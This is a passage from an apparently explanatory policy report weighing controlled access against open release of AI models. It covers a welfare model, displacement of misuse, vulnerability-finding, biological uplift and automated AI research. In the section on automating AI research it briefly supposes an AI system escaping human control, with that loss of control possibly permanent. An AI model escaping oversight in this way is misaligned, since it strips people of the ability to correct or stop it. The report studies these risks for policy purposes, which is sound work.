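| Irreversible loss rises to 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 months |
| Irreversible loss rises to 1 or more | 1 or more | None | Never |

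In the last row, controlled access is better no matter how quickly adversaries can find a substitute. Conversely, if the benefits of release are large enough, θ falls below zero and release is better even if adversaries would never get the capability otherwise.

Opportunists can matter more than sophisticated adversaries. At Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year under controlled access. Release would therefore raise the share with the capability after a year by 39 percentage points among sophisticated adversaries and 50 among defenders. The share would rise by almost 100 points among opportunists, who do not look for substitutes. Removable safeguards are useful mainly against opportunists, so they can be worth including even though a skilled attacker will remove them.

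Commey also compares four policies by computer: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by release, release with safeguards, and release with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in 8% of cases when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and in 32% when Commey widened it.

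### What the welfare model omits

Nobody has measured the model's main inputs, so Commey presents the numbers as illustrations. The open-weight lag is not a substitute for λ_S, because a criminal group may take months to put a published AI model to use, or may steal a closed one before any open equivalent exists. The model also takes the harm from a catastrophe as given, so readers cannot use it to decide how much weight a pandemic should have.

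For open weights, the most serious flaw is the assumption that adversaries and defenders get their substitutes independently. If DeepSeek publishes an equivalent model, adversaries, defenders and opportunists all get it on the same day. If a rival's publication were the only other way to get the capability, withholding would make a difference only until the rival published. How soon the rival published would change how much was at stake, but not which policy was better.

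The difference in value between withholding a model and releasing it is proportional to 1/(ρ + λ), where ρ is the discount rate and λ is the yearly rate at which a rival publishes. At a discount rate of 0.5, this factor is 2 if no rival ever publishes and 0.4 if one does so after six months on average. The difference therefore shrinks by four-fifths, whether withholding is good or bad. A developer that cannot influence its rivals may greatly overestimate how much its decision matters, and an agreement that slows all of them can be worth considerably more than one developer's restraint.

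The model also treats access as all or nothing, so an AI model that finds flaws well but cannot carry out a whole attack does not fit neatly. The two sides do not learn from each other or react to each other's efforts. Abuse of a controlled service, by a provider that spies on customers or cuts them off unfairly, is counted only as part of a single cost.

### Whether restriction moves risk out of sight

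Commey models misuse under controlled access as a fixed amount, and so also leaves out the displacement Gomes warns of, in which restriction drives people to places where nobody can observe them. Tech Policy Press similarly says that broad export controls may push activity into other jurisdictions and make it harder to know where models are going.

Displacement makes a restriction counterproductive only if too few people give up. Suppose 1,000 attackers use hosts that catch 30% of them, leaving 700 free to act. If a ban on hosting makes 600 give up and 400 move to private machines, where nobody catches them, the ban leaves 400 free to act instead of 700, although officials can't see any of them. If only 200 give up, 800 are free to act and the ban has made things worse. In general, the ban helps when the share of attackers who give up is larger than the share hosts would have caught. There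 are no good measurements of either share.

Whether prevention or management works better probably depends on the type of attacker. Opportunists give up easily, so a ban may work well against them. A determined crew would move elsewhere, away from hosts that might have caught some of its members. A ban also harms honest users, and Gomes is especially concerned about those in poorer countries. One study Gomes cites found that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with the processors AI needs. Elsewhere, a small open-weight model on a local server may be the main alternative to sending data abroad.

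Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, particularly for extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may cancel the gain if governments offer no supervised alternative. This argument is reasonable for models that have equivalents elsewhere, but weaker for a capability that no open-weight model has yet, because people who cannot get it from its developer have no other model to switch to. They might try theft or a fraudulent account, but both are harder than downloading a file.

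The argument therefore gets stronger as a capability ages. Withholding a new ability displaces few people, while banning K3 now would displace many.

### Finding software flaws

The case for prevention is weakest for the ability to find flaws in software. Several developers have published models that are good at this, so withholding one more does little to hinder an attacker who can use another. Commey finds that if adversaries already have an equivalent, withholding is justified only when the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it avoids outweigh the protection defenders lose.

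Defenders can lose a lot when hosted models refuse to help them, as Hugging Face found in July. Most losses from hacking are also recoverable, but a patient's death while a hospital's systems are down is not.

Early access for defenders still makes sense when the ability first appears in a closed model, but its length matters less than what they do with it. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and adversaries get a substitute after three months. A head start of a whole year then has only an 11% chance of producing protection before adversaries catch up. The probability that it does is

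μ / (μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)]

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place and τ is the length of the head start in years. Even an unlimited head start would raise the chance only to one in nine. If defenders could act in three months instead of two years, a one-year head start would succeed almost half the time.

This is another reason to pay for repairs. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-assisted findings and pass them to government and critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the announcement said the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank findings but gave no figures for repairs.

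Breaking into a whole defended network is a different ability from finding flaws. In the tests of K3 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models were still well behind the best closed ones at this, so delay could keep it from many attackers for some months. A government should treat the two abilities separately. It could accept that flaw-finding has spread and still ask developers to hold back a model that can take over a defended network by itself.

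### Helping a novice make a pathogen

Several of the model's terms support the opposite conclusion for biology. The people of most concern are novices, who have few other ways to get expert help. Relatively few defenders need an AI model that can guide a stranger through making a pathogen, and a vaccine laboratory can get that help through a vetted service. Open release would therefore help novices most and add rather little protection.

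The irreversible loss could also be very large. In the worked example, a one-time loss equal to the harm sophisticated adversaries do in one year was enough to rule out release at any speed. The expected loss from a small chance of a severe pandemic could be many times greater. Prevention is the right aim here as long as no developer has published such a model.

Falling costs mean that this will not last indefinitely, but even a short delay can be valuable when the stakes are high. If a rival would publish after six months on average, withholding keeps only a fifth of its value in the example above, but preventing a fifth of the harm from a possible pandemic could still be a large benefit. That benefit depends on governments using the time to prepare.

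Displacement is a weaker objection for the same reason. A programmer whose company bans one model can easily find another, but a novice who cannot get expert biological help from a closed model may find no open model that can provide it. The main uncertainty is still how much any model helps. If nearly all the difficulty turned out to be in the practical work, releasing a model would do much less harm and withholding it would be much less useful.

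### Automating AI research

An AI system that could do most of the work of AI researchers would be a frontier target, at least at first. Its holder would need the weights and many chips, both to run copies of the system and to test the copies' ideas by training other models. If each copy needed 24 H100s, as K3 does, 1,000 copies would need 24,000 chips, about 32 times the threshold in the American chip rule. Fewer chips would be enough to run the copies if each did several researchers' work at once, but experiments would add to the total.

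An individual with a published copy could therefore do much less with it than a large company could. The holders who mattered most would be a few developers and governments with enormous data centres, which is much closer to the situation in 1998. Governments could find them, bargain with them and threaten their chip supply. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could agree to notify each other before starting large training runs. They base the idea on a 1972 deal in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres.

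It is less clear what defence against loss of control would mean. Outside researchers could use published weights to study how such systems fail, and there would also be dangers if only one company had the weights. But if automated research led to a system that escaped human control, the loss of control might be permanent, and faster patching would not help much. Commey's model can represent this only as a very large, irreversible harm, but people disagree about whether the harm would be that large or irreversible.

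The need for chips may also offer less protection over time. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models that can improve algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach dangerous capabilities. If costs fell by a factor of 20 each year instead of 10, the group with $10,000 in the earlier example would wait about three years instead of four. Automated research at a few large companies could in this way speed the spread of every other capability, including help with pathogens, even if those companies never published the weights of the system that did the research.
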